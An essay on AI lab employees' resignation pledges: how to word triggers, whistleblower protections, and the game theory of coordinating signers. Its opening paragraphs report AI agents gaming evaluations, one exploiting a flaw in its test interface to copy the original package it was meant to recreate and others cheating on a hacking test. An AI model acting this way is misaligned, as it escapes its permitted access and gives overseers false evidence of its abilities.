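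A pledge can say in advance how to count results obtained by cheating, but the right rule depends on what the signers fear. OpenAI describes an agent assigned to recreate a software package. The agent found an unknown flaw in the testing interface, used it to reach the original package, copied it and received a high reward. The result is worthless as a test of programming, but it is rather impressive evidence of hacking ability, so a pledge about dangerous hacking skills should probably count it.

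Evaluators also have to know what earns a high score on their own test. The Hugging Face attack began with a hacking evaluation, ExploitGym, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text. The published version checks whether the model found the text and whether it used the intended weakness. OpenAI's internal version left out the second check, and most of the agents had already obtained the right text by cheating. A signer who saw only the scores could not have distinguished those agents from ones that had solved the problem properly.

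A company can also announce that it does not know whether a model has crossed a threshold. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyber capability in its safety framework. It designated the model Critical on 1 September. For the 25 days in between, signers would not have known whether a trigger that read "the lab trains a model that reaches Critical" had been met. Some would have thought they should act at once, and others that nothing had happened yet.

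A pledge could use the lower bar, with "the lab cannot rule out Critical" as its trigger. Signers could then have acted on 7 August, based on a public statement that all of them could read. However, OpenAI chose the wording of that statement. A lab that expects 400 resignations if it admits uncertainty can describe the same results more confidently, or delay the tests that would raise the question, so the clause would do the most damage to a candid company.

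A better clause would cover what the lab does while it is unsure. Signers could promise to act if the lab cannot rule out that a model is Critical but keeps using it without the safeguards a Critical model would require. The lab could then admit doubt without triggering the pledge, as long as it took those precautions. OpenAI might well have passed this test in August, since Axios reported late that month that the company was still pausing some model work and had delayed Astra's release. But to confirm this, a signer would have had to know which work continued and under what safeguards. The staff doing that work could see this, but they might not have been free to tell the other signers.

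## What an employee may tell the other signers

Suppose one of the invented lab's twelve evaluators has signed the pledge. She sees the lab continue training past the danger threshold without the required safeguards, and the other 399 signers need to hear about it. But she has also signed a confidentiality agreement, and like most US employees she works "at will", which means the company can dismiss her without giving a reason. She may lose her job for telling the other signers unless a law protects that conversation.

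If she works in California, three sets of rules matter most:

- SB 53, a California law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, protects some reports about AI dangers. It adds to section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which protects reports of lawbreaking in any industry.
- Section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the US Code shields people from trade-secret claims when they report suspected lawbreaking in confidence.
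- Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act, the main federal labour law, protects employees who act together.

| Whom she tells | California whistleblower law | Trade-secret immunity | Section 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager or the internal channel | Protects her | Does not apply | Protects group complaints about working conditions |
| A regulator | Protects her | Applies if she reports in confidence | Has little bearing |
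| Her lawyer | Does not list lawyers | Applies on the same terms | Has little bearing |
| Signers at her company | Protects her only if the listener has authority to investigate or correct the problem | Does not apply | Protects talk of joint action, but perhaps not the test result |
| Signers elsewhere, or the public | Does not list them | Does not apply | Uncertain |

A gap in the table doesn't make a conversation illegal. It means that her confidentiality agreement and the company's rules still apply.

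### Her manager and the internal channel

SB 53 gives its fullest protection to "covered employees", defined in the text on the legal site FindLaw as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An evaluator almost certainly qualifies. An engineer who keeps the computing cluster running may not. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, a court may have to settle whom the definition covers.

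A covered employee may report to someone with authority over her, or to another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. According to the section's text on FindLaw, she needs reasonable cause to believe either that the lab's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk or that the lab has broken the state's transparency rules for frontier AI.

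She would struggle to show a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The transparency rules fit her case better. They require a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, so continuing to train without the promised safeguards would itself break the law. Any employee may report that violation under section 1102.5, even if she is not a covered employee.

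Releasing a model without its safety report could break the transparency rules too. The pledge's clause on military use has much weaker legal backing. SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and a lab's rules on military customers may not be part of its safety framework.

A signer might not know whether these rules bind her employer. A frontier developer is one that has used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and a large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. Labs seldom publish how many operations they used. In January 2026 LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one, though the list has probably grown since.

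Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously. The company must send the reporting employee monthly updates and pass reports to its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though a report does not go to any director accused in it. OpenAI's directors had no such arrangement in 2022, when, according to Helen Toner, they learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. Even with this channel, a training run could finish before the quarterly report arrives, and anonymity gives an employee little protection when only twelve people have seen the result.

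An employee can use the reporting channel if she believes her report in good faith, but SB 53's ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI notes that if she has only an honest suspicion and the company works out who she is, she may have no claim under that ban.

Even a protected report may change nothing. OpenAI staff warned that the company was supervising its model tests poorly, but executives dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). SB 53 requires a company to tell the person who made a report what it has done in response, but doesn't require it to tell her colleagues.

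### A regulator or a lawyer

An employee doesn't have to report to her manager first. SB 53 protects reports to California's Attorney General or a federal authority, and the state runs a hotline for them.

A report to the state may not become public for a long time. The law keeps even some of the companies' own filings confidential. According to a California Assembly legislative analysis, lawmakers removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure rules, so the state's emergency office receives only confidential summaries of them. An official could therefore be investigating the evaluator's report without the other 399 signers knowing.

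If the company punishes her, she can sue. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment, and the company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. The court can order the company to pay her legal fees. The state's penalty for retaliation is up to $10,000, about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

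Shifting the burden of proof matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and other employees deciding whether to speak up probably can't either.

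Contractors have less protection than employees because SB 53 does not cover them. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible, and the Assembly's analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes. SB 53 also would not protect staff at outside testing firms such as Irregular, which knew about Gemini's break-ins weeks before the public did.

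A lawyer is the safest person for her to talk to. GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* protects her from liability under trade-secret law if she discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney. It counts contractors and consultants as employees. Employers must mention this immunity in any confidentiality agreement covering trade secrets or lose the right to some damages, so she may find it in her own contract.

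But she must make the disclosure "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". Asking a lawyer how to approach the Attorney General meets that condition, but giving a lawyer the test record so that he can tell 399 people to resign probably doesn't. A lawyer who acts as an intermediary for a pledge could run into the same problem. The immunity also covers only trade-secret law, so the company might still be able to sue her for breach of contract.

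The protection also doesn't excuse obtaining material without permission. A signer who used a company search tool to open files outside her project could have trouble relying on the protection, even if she gave the files only to her lawyer.

### Signers at the same company

SB 53 protects her least when she tells the other signers, the people the pledge depends on. Of those 399, it protects her only if she tells someone who has authority over her, or a covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. Most have no such authority. Four hundred people who threaten to resign may have enough bargaining power to make the company change course, but that doesn't give them the authority the statute requires. If the lab chose its evaluators at random, one or two of the other eleven would be signers, and they already know the result.

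Section 1102.5 protects what she tells a slightly wider range of colleagues, because the colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation doesn't have to be a covered employee. It still wouldn't protect a message to the whole group.

Section 7 comes closest to covering such a message. GovInfo's *Title 29—Labor* shows that it gives employees the right to organise and to engage in "concerted activities" for collective bargaining or "other mutual aid or protection". Employees have this right whether or not they belong to a union, and employers may not interfere with it. The NLRB, the federal board that enforces the Act, counts strikes among these activities. CalChamber's *Overly Broad Confidentiality Provisions*, written for employers, warns that the board has ruled against confidentiality terms that interfere with these rights. The paper includes safety among the working conditions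 employees may discuss.

The evaluator therefore has a good argument that she may talk to colleagues about joining a pledge, what it should cover and whether to strike. Her right to tell them the test result is less clear. Safety in labour law usually means the safety of the people doing the work. A lab could argue that a model's ability to help build a weapon is a matter of public safety rather than worker safety, and that the lab had good reason to keep the result confidential. She could reply that the lab's broken promise affects whether she and her colleagues are willing to keep working there. The words "mutual aid or protection" are broad enough for her to make that argument, but she can't be confident of winning it.

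An employee has less protection the more useful her message is to the other signers. "We should meet this week to discuss whether to act" reveals almost nothing and is close to ordinary organising. Attaching the signed test record would let the other signers check her claim, but that is also the message the company could most easily punish her for sending.

The Act also excludes supervisors, so a signer who leads research and directs other people's work may have no right under Section 7 to join in, although she is more likely than most to know what happened.

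The statutes mostly protect reports to authorities better than messages to fellow signers. California also protects reports to management, and section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects a good deal of conversation between colleagues, but neither gives an employee a dependable right to tell all the other signers what she saw in the test.

### Signers at other companies and the public

A signer at another lab has even less right to hear the result. Federal labour law allows employees of different companies to support one another, so section 7 can cover a pledge signed at several labs. But sharing the result outside the company may also disclose a trade secret.

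Federal law punishes theft of trade secrets with up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors must show, among other things, that the person intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically and knew or intended that the owner would be harmed. An evaluator who warns a colleague at her own lab is unlikely to fit that description. If she tells an employee of a rival lab how the dangerous model works, a prosecutor has a stronger case, even if she meant only to trigger the pledge.

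The conditional stoppage proposed on LessWrong also includes Alibaba and DeepSeek. An employee who passed a trade secret to someone at either company could face a charge of economic espionage, a separate offence that carries up to 15 years in prison, if prosecutors could show that she intended or knew it would benefit a foreign government. The LessWrong design avoids this risk because its signers exchange only a count of signatures.

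Labour law also bars a union from calling a strike to make one company stop doing business with another. If Anthropic's staff struck because Anthropic was building a looped transformer, as in the Astral Codex Ten scenario, the dispute would be with their own employer. A union at a cloud company would have a much weaker legal case if it struck to stop the company from selling computing power to Anthropic.

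Companies that coordinate also face legal risks. Lau and colleagues report that after the heads of several labs backed slower development in September 2026, four paying subscribers to AI chatbots filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law. That claim concerns companies, not employees, but a lab's lawyers would have one more reason to object if its staff were exchanging training plans with a competitor's staff.

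SB 53 doesn't list journalists or the public among those a whistleblower may tell. In the EU, the AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of violations of the Act. The Directive protects reports inside the company and to authorities. It also protects public disclosure if earlier reports brought no proper response, or if the employee reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. It covers contractors and, as LawAI notes in comparing it with SB 53, family members.

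An evaluator in Paris might therefore be protected if she told a newspaper but not if she told 399 colleagues, because a message to a closed group is neither a report to an authority nor a public disclosure. Evaluators at Google DeepMind in London can't rely on the Directive, since the UK has left the EU and has its own whistleblower law.

### Classified work

None of these protections lets an employee share classified information with other signers. The trade-secret immunity explicitly leaves other legal prohibitions in place. An employee may pass classified information only to people who have the right clearance and need it for their work, and giving it to anyone else can be a crime even if she is trying to protect the public. Few of the other signers are likely to have the clearance, and those who do may not need the information for their jobs. She can still use official routes, such as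 an inspector general.

The difference between classified and merely confidential facts matters when wording a trigger. Google staff could openly discuss their company's classified deal with the Pentagon once the press had reported it. An employee cleared to see a forbidden use of Gemini could report it through official routes, but she couldn't lawfully tell the people who had promised to resign over it.

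### The bills in Congress

A federal bill could widen protection for AI employees without doing much for pledges. Senator Chuck Grassley and five co-sponsors from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a summary of the bill, lists Congress, the Justice Department and the employee's boss as those an employee could tell. If the company retaliated, she could get her job back and twice the pay she had lost.

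Fellow signers aren't on that list. The bill's supporters mostly describe it as a way to get warnings to the government. One, quoted by the Office of Senator Coons (2025), praised it for ensuring that security concerns "reach regulators".

Grassley tried to pass the bill in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, and the bill already has Democratic co-sponsors.

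Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could affect the state protections. It would set federal safety rules for the largest models. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to the office of its co-author Lori Trahan, the bill would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. By November, Trahan was reworking it to override only state laws less strict than the federal one, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Whether SB 53's whistleblower section would survive depends on the bill's final wording.

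Whistleblower protection varies by state. According to LawAI, New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and protects reports of serious danger to even one person. In September 2026, California passed laws to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors, which should put more outsiders in a position to notice a broken pledge. But California's SB 53 does not protect evaluators at outside firms who report one.

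### Contracts and the case for secrecy

Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused with nearly $2 million at stake. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complaining that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

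Terms like these would be especially damaging to a resignation pledge. Signers expect to lose their unvested shares, but under OpenAI's old terms they could also have lost their vested shares unless they agreed not to criticise the company they had left in protest.

SB 53 now bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from reporting to the people the law lists or making reports that section 1102.5 protects. It still lets developers forbid those employees from telling anyone else, subject to section 7. In the DeepMind dispute over a contract clause, researchers complained of a "lifetime gag" that could silence criticism.

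The companies have serious reasons for secrecy, and some concern safety. Someone who copied a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, could run the model without the lab's safeguards. SB 53 treats unauthorised access to weights that leads to injury or loss of property as a critical safety incident. Fear of spies also motivated a bill that two senators introduced in September 2026. It would make large Pentagon AI suppliers report how they vet staff and control access, and notify the Defense Department within 72 hours of an acute national security risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). One of the senators, Jim Banks, said adversaries were working to "exploit any weak link".

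A lab may also have legitimate reasons to keep its test records private. A record that shows how a model helped with a biological weapon might help someone build one. Rivals can learn what is possible from evidence of a new capability. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, and news of a dangerous result could affect the share price.

These reasons justify restricting the weights, the training methods and the details of dangerous tests. They are weaker reasons to hide that a lab has broken its own safety framework, which signers could learn from a single sentence. But that sentence is hard to verify without evidence, and adding evidence brings the evaluator closer to the material that the company has good reason to protect.

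### What departing employees have revealed

Former colleagues may learn little from a resignation, even though employees who resign have less to lose by speaking. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 7 September 2026 was widely read but revealed very little about what had happened inside the company.

Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He thought that staff at OpenAI had not understood the stakes, and that staff at Anthropic understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first". He urged other researchers to consider calling for different conditions.

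Axios' *Scoop* reported that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, and that his post had more than 115 million views. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that pressure to race would lead a company to cut corners later.

Two Anthropic employees publicly backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. These are striking statements for current employees to publish, but they concern beliefs and unsolved research problems, so a signer could not have learned from them that Anthropic had trained a particular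 model without a required safeguard.

The warning did reach Congress. Marsha Blackburn, a co-sponsor of the whistleblower bill, quoted Coxon's prediction of "superhuman systems that can hack anything" when she argued for new laws in *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* (Blackburn, 2026).

Some other departing employees have revealed more. Jan Leike wrote about his team's compute at OpenAI, and Alex Turner wrote about Google's Pentagon deal. Both disclosed facts about resources or decisions they had dealt with directly, but neither disclosed a confidential test result. Confidentiality agreements may explain part of that, but Coxon's account suggests that he simply had not seen the company cross such a line.

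## Why one signer's knowledge does not start joint action

Suppose the evaluator in the invented lab accepts the legal risk and tells a few colleagues what she saw. Any signer who hears this has to decide whether the lab crossed the red line and whether enough other signers will act.

### How much a rumour is worth

Most signers would hear about a crossing as a rumour. Under Bayes' rule, how much the rumour should change their beliefs depends on how likely it would be if the lab had crossed the line, compared with how likely it would be if the lab had not.

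In an example with invented numbers, a signer initially puts the chance that the lab has crossed the line at 5 per cent. If it has, a rumour reaches her with probability 0.6. If it hasn't, a rumour still reaches her with probability 0.1, because people misread charts and delays. Out of 1,000 such situations, the lab crosses the line in 50, and she hears a rumour in 30 of those. She also hears a rumour in 95 of the other 950. So 30 of the 125 rumours are true, or 24 per cent.

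The same calculation covers other things she might hear.

| What she hears | Probability if the lab crossed the line | Probability if it did not | Chance of a crossing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2% |
| One rumour | 0.6 | 0.1 | 24% |
| Two rumours from one source | 0.6 | 0.1 | 24% |
| Two rumours, with an even chance that they share a source | 0.48 | 0.055 | 31% |
| Two independent rumours | 0.36 | 0.01 | 65% |
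| Three independent rumours | 0.216 | 0.001 | 92% |

Two rumours from one source are no stronger evidence than one, because the second person would have repeated the story whether or not it was true. If the signer thinks the two rumours are as likely to share a source as to be independent, the second raises the chance that the story is true only from 24 to 31 per cent, compared with 65 per cent if they were known to be independent.

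When only twelve people have seen the test result, a signer who hears about it from three teams may be hearing one evaluator's account three times. She could ask each colleague where the story came from, but colleagues who want to protect the evaluator will refuse to say. This secrecy makes the warning less convincing, because the signer can't tell whether the reports are independent.

Documents are stronger evidence because they rarely appear when the line has not been crossed. Suppose a signer has a 10 per cent chance of receiving a copy of the signed test record if the lab crossed the line, and a 0.1 per cent chance of receiving a forged one if it did not. Seeing the record would raise her estimate of the probability that the lab crossed the line from 5 per cent to 84 per cent. But if the lab did cross it, there is a 90 per cent chance that she would never see the record.

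### How sure she must be of the others

Suppose the signer is certain that the lab crossed the line. If she and enough others resign, the lab changes course and she gains a benefit, b. If she resigns and too few others do, she takes a loss, c, which includes her unvested shares. If she stays, she gains and loses nothing. Resigning is therefore worth qb − (1 − q)c on average, where q is the probability that enough others will resign. This is above zero only when q is greater than c/(b + c).

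If the cost c equals the benefit b, she should resign only if she is more than 50 per cent sure that the others will too. The threshold rises to 75 per cent if the cost is three times the benefit, and to 90 per cent if it is nine times. Signers at the same lab will have different thresholds, since a researcher whose visa depends on the job has more to lose than one whose shares have already vested.

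In practice a signer is unsure about both the crossing and the other signers. If resigning over a false alarm would be as bad for her as resigning with too few others, the probability that both the lab crossed the line and enough others will act has to exceed 75 per cent. Two independent rumours are not enough even if she is certain that everyone else will resign, because they put the probability of a crossing at only 65 per cent. With three, she would also have to be about 82 per cent sure that enough others would act on a real crossing.

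The people who draft a pledge can reduce how confident a signer must be in the others before she acts. Signers could give an outside party resignation letters that take effect only if enough arrive, say 240 from 400 signers. If too few arrive, each signer keeps her job and her shares, so she can submit a letter even when she is much less sure that the others will. She still takes some risk, because the company might find out who sent letters.

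Without such an arrangement, each signer's decision depends on her guess about what the others will do, and their decisions depend partly on their guesses about her. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. The two stable outcomes are that everyone resigns or everyone stays, depending on what the signers expect of one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, David Hume may have been the first to say explicitly, in 1740, that coordination depends on people knowing what to expect from one another.

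### The electronic mail game

Signers may still fail to act together after telling each other what they know and confirming that they have heard. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, gave an example in which this happens no matter how many confirmations arrive.

The players in his game can be the evaluator and an engineer who has also signed. Each gains if they resign together after the lab crosses the line. A player who resigns alone, or when the lab hasn't crossed the line, loses three times that gain. Only the evaluator can see whether the lab crossed it. If it did, her computer automatically sends the engineer a message. Each computer automatically answers every message it receives, but each message has a 10 per cent chance of being lost, which ends the exchange. The players see only how many messages their own computer has sent.

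1. If the evaluator's count is 0, the lab did not cross the line, and she stays.
2. If the engineer's count is 0, no message has reached him. Either there was no crossing or the first message went missing. With a 5 per cent prior chance of a crossing, he can be 99.5 per cent sure that there was none, so he stays.
3. If the evaluator's count is 1, she knows about the crossing but has had no reply. Either her message went missing, which has a probability of 0.1, or it arrived and his reply went missing, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The chance that he heard nothing, and is therefore staying, is 0.1/0.19, or about 53 per cent. That leaves at most a 47 per cent chance that he will resign with her. She needs more than 75 per cent, so she stays.
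4. If the engineer's count is 1, he knows about the crossing and has replied. Either his reply went missing, in which case her count is still 1 and she is staying, or it arrived and her next message went missing. The odds are the same as in step 3, so he stays too.
5. The same argument applies when the evaluator's count is 2, then when the engineer's is, and so on without end.

When both counts reach 3, the evaluator and the engineer both know about the crossing, each knows that the other knows, and each knows several further layers of the same kind, but both still stay. More reliable messaging hardly helps. If only one message in 100 were lost, an exchange would run to about 100 messages on average, and the sender of the last one would still think it slightly more likely than not that the message had been lost.

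The argument requires that a signer would lose more by acting alone than they would gain by acting with others. If the threshold were 40 per cent, a 47 per cent chance that others would act too could be enough, and the reasoning would fail at step 3.

*Faulty Communication*, a paper on variations of Rubinstein's game, extends the result to more than two players who meet publicly in groups but never all together. Four hundred signers who talk in separate encrypted chats and at private dinners would be in much the same position.

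### Common p-belief

Common knowledge would solve the problem, but a group of 400 people can almost never have it in the strict sense. Even at a meeting of the whole staff, somebody may not be listening. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) proposes a weaker condition, common p-belief, which replaces certainty with a probability of at least p.

Roughly, a fact is common p-belief if everyone is at least p sure of it, everyone is at least p sure that everyone is that sure, and so on. The exact definition is easier to check because it requires only a single event, such as a meeting or an announcement. Whenever that event happens, everyone must be at least p sure that it happened and at least p sure of the fact.

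Suppose an outside party that both signers trust confirms the crossing and emails the evaluator and the engineer at the same moment. Each email has a 10 per cent chance of going missing, as before, and both signers know that the outside party always writes to both of them. When both emails arrive, each signer is 90 per cent sure that the other's email arrived too. The crossing is then common 0.9-belief. If both plan to resign on receiving the email, each can be 90 per cent sure that the other will resign too, which is above the 75 per cent they need.

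*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) analyses a game of this kind, with a mediator who informs both players in the same way. The players can coordinate on the risky joint action if the message failure rate is below a threshold that depends on the payoffs. In the pledge example, that threshold is 25 per cent.

The outcome differs from Rubinstein's game because neither signer has to worry about whether a confirmation got through. The emails are no more reliable than the messages in that game, and there are fewer of them. In Rubinstein's game, the person who sent the last message is never more than 47 per cent sure that it arrived, so the crossing never becomes common p-belief for any p above one half.

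Many layers of near-certainty are not equivalent to common p-belief. Morris (1999) compared different ways of replacing "knowledge" with "belief with probability p" and found that they lead to very different notions. Two people can be 99 per cent sure of a fact, 99 per cent sure that the other is 99 per cent sure, and so on, with each statement true on its own. Morris proved that this can hold almost all the time without the fact ever being common p-belief, even for a p only just above one half.

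A large group has an advantage over two people if the pledge can succeed without everyone. Suppose the outside party emails all 400 signers, each reads the email with probability 0.9, and 240 resignations are enough. About 360 signers will read it. Any one of them can be almost certain that at least 240 have read it, as long as no single fault, such as a company spam filter, blocks most of the emails.

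### Whether real people need this much

People don't usually reason like the players in Rubinstein's game. Friends who text to arrange a meeting stop after one or two replies. Strzalecki, an economist who studies limited depth of reasoning, treats the game as a standard example of how people do not follow such inductive arguments to the end. So signers might well resign together on less than common knowledge.

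Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker tested how much people need in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014). They ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. The researchers paired participants as a butcher and a baker, who could work alone for a small but certain profit or try to work together, on hot dogs and buns, for a larger one. Trying to work together paid off only if the partner did the same. What varied was how the players learned that conditions were good:

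- With private knowledge, a player knew that conditions were good but not whether the partner knew.
- With shared knowledge, a messenger told both players, and one or both knew something about what the other had heard.
- With common knowledge, a loudspeaker announced it to everyone.

In Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), Thomas said that about 15 per cent of players tried to work together when they had private knowledge, 50 per cent when they had shared knowledge and 85 per cent when they had common knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, which reports a 2016 talk by Pinker, gives the figures as about 10 per cent, just under half and about 90 per cent.

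The objection is therefore partly right, because half of the participants cooperated on shared knowledge, and none would have if they had behaved like the players in Rubinstein's game. But if two players each cooperate half the time and decide independently, both cooperate in only a quarter of pairs, compared with 72 per cent of pairs when the rate is 85 per cent. Among 400 signers who decide independently, a 50 per cent rate would produce about 200 resignations and almost never as many as 240, while an 85 per cent rate would produce about 340.

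These rates come from strangers playing for small sums, so the percentages would likely be different at a lab, though the direction of the effect is probably more reliable than its size. Signers have promised one another to act, which should make them more willing to do so, but they could also lose millions of dollars, which should make them less willing.

People can also be too ready to coordinate. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020), 802 participants each played one of two colleagues who arrive at work ten minutes apart. Each knows only their own arrival time and chooses between the canteen and the office. The best outcome is for both to go to the canteen, provided both arrived before 9:00. They are penalized heavily if they choose differently.

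Someone who arrives at 8:50 can't safely choose the canteen, because the colleague may arrive at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 has to worry that the colleague will arrive at 8:50 and choose the office for that reason, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier arrival time, back to 8:10. The players can rule out a mismatch only if both always go to the office. In the main experiment, with 680 people recruited online, that strategy would have left each player with $9.80 of a $10 bonus after ten rounds. Players kept $2.36 on average, and only 14 per cent of pairs had any money left.

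Most failures to coordinate happened near the cut-off. When both players arrived before 8:50, they met in the canteen more than 80 per cent of the time. When one of them arrived at 8:50, the two players made different choices in almost half the pairs. Participants did not learn to avoid this, and fewer than 4 per cent recognised afterwards that no arrival time would have made the canteen safe.

This suggests that a pledge could start without a public announcement, but with a risk to some signers. Signers who have discussed a crossing thoroughly would often act together. Those who heard about it from one friend are more like the person arriving at 8:50, and if they overestimate what the others know, some of them will resign almost alone.

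### What a public announcement adds

Every signer learns the same thing from a public announcement at about the same time, and can see that the others have learned it too. They don't need to exchange confirmations, the last of which might get lost. If the same 400 people learned the same facts through private messages, none of them might have a good idea of how many others had heard.

People do seem to draw this inference from public events. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, showed participants cartoons of two security guards who both see a student spill coffee. The guards were either in the open, where they could see each other watching, or hidden from each other by bookshelves. Participants then considered a statement with 18 layers of the form "Sally knows that I'm aware that she realizes…". When the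 guards were in the open, 89.5 per cent agreed that such a belief was justified, compared with 17.5 per cent when the shelves hid them. The study had only 57 participants after exclusions, and they judged what the guards knew rather than what they would do.

For a pledge, the announcement only has to be public among the signers. One email with all 400 addresses visible comes close. Sending the same text in 400 separate emails does not, unless the sender tells each signer that the others are getting it too and the signers believe it. If the signers' names are secret, the outside party that holds them is best placed to send the announcement. A public signature tally also works in this way, because each signer can see it and knows that the others can too.

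Publicising a claim doesn't make it more likely to be true. If a newspaper prints the evaluator's rumour without checking it, every signer learns of it and knows that the others have too, but each should still put the chance of a crossing at about 24 per cent. The conflicting accounts of what happened to OpenAI's Preparedness team were just as public, but staff outside the team couldn't tell from them what had happened.

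An announcement does not make anyone act. All 400 signers could know that the lab crossed the line, know that the others know, and still stay because each expects the rest to stay. The pledge helps if it commits signers to resign within 30 days of a named event, because once that event is announced, each signer also knows what the others have promised to do and by when.

### Signers who would leave alone

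Some people have a reason to leave even if nobody else does. Alex Turner left Google for reasons of conscience, which would have been just as good if nobody else had left. Suppose leaving is worth an amount a to a signer whatever the others do. Her threshold then falls from c/(b + c) to (c − a)/(b + c). If c is 3 and b is 1, the threshold is 75 per cent when a is 0, 50 per cent when a is 1, and zero when a is 3. Once a is as large as c, she no longer needs to consider what the other signers will do.

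A signer who acts alone still has to know whether the lab crossed the line. If she has only one rumour, there is a 76 per cent chance that she would be leaving the lab over something that did not happen. The signers best placed to act alone are therefore those who saw the crossing themselves, such as the evaluator.

If a signer who knows the red line was crossed resigns openly, other signers can see that she left. Her resignation is better evidence than a rumour because few people give up their shares over something they only half believe. But she has to tell the others what happened, and her confidentiality agreement may prevent that.

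A few unconditional resignations can still set off many more if everyone can see them. Suppose 10 of the 400 signers would resign whatever the others did, another 40 would resign once 10 had, and the remaining 350 would resign once 50 had. All 400 would then resign. If only 8 were willing to resign first, the other 392 would stay.

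## Events anyone can see, and what they prove

Signers avoid much of this trouble when a pledge names a public event, because everyone can learn of it at about the same time and nobody has to break a confidentiality agreement. But if the invented lab's pledge names the launch of a new model, signers still have to work out what the launch shows about the lab's conduct.

A pledge could use at least seven kinds of public event. The lab itself produces most of them.

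| Event | Who produces it | Does the lab control timing and wording? | What it establishes about conduct inside the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model release | The lab | Yes | The lab chose to offer the model to outsiders |
| System card or risk report | The lab | Wording, and timing within legal limits | What the lab claims to have tested and found |
| Change to a safety framework | The lab | Yes, though the law may set a deadline for publishing it | What the lab now promises |
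| Capability designation | The lab | Yes | The lab believes, or cannot rule out, that the model has a dangerous ability |
| Government contract | The lab and a government agency | Partly, since the agency or a leak can reveal it | Which uses the lab has agreed to allow |
| Regulator's finding | A public authority | No | The authority believes that it has evidence of a breach |
| Missing document | The lab, by not publishing | It decides whether to publish, but the law may set the deadline | The lab left out something it owed, if it really owed it |

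### Releases and system cards

Signers can usually agree that a release has happened, except when only a few customers get the model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a state law on frontier AI that takes effect in January 2027, has a definition of deployment they could borrow. Under the act, a lab deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Giving the model to fifty paying customers would therefore be deployment, but a lab could still describe its first customers as outside testers, whose access would not be deployment.

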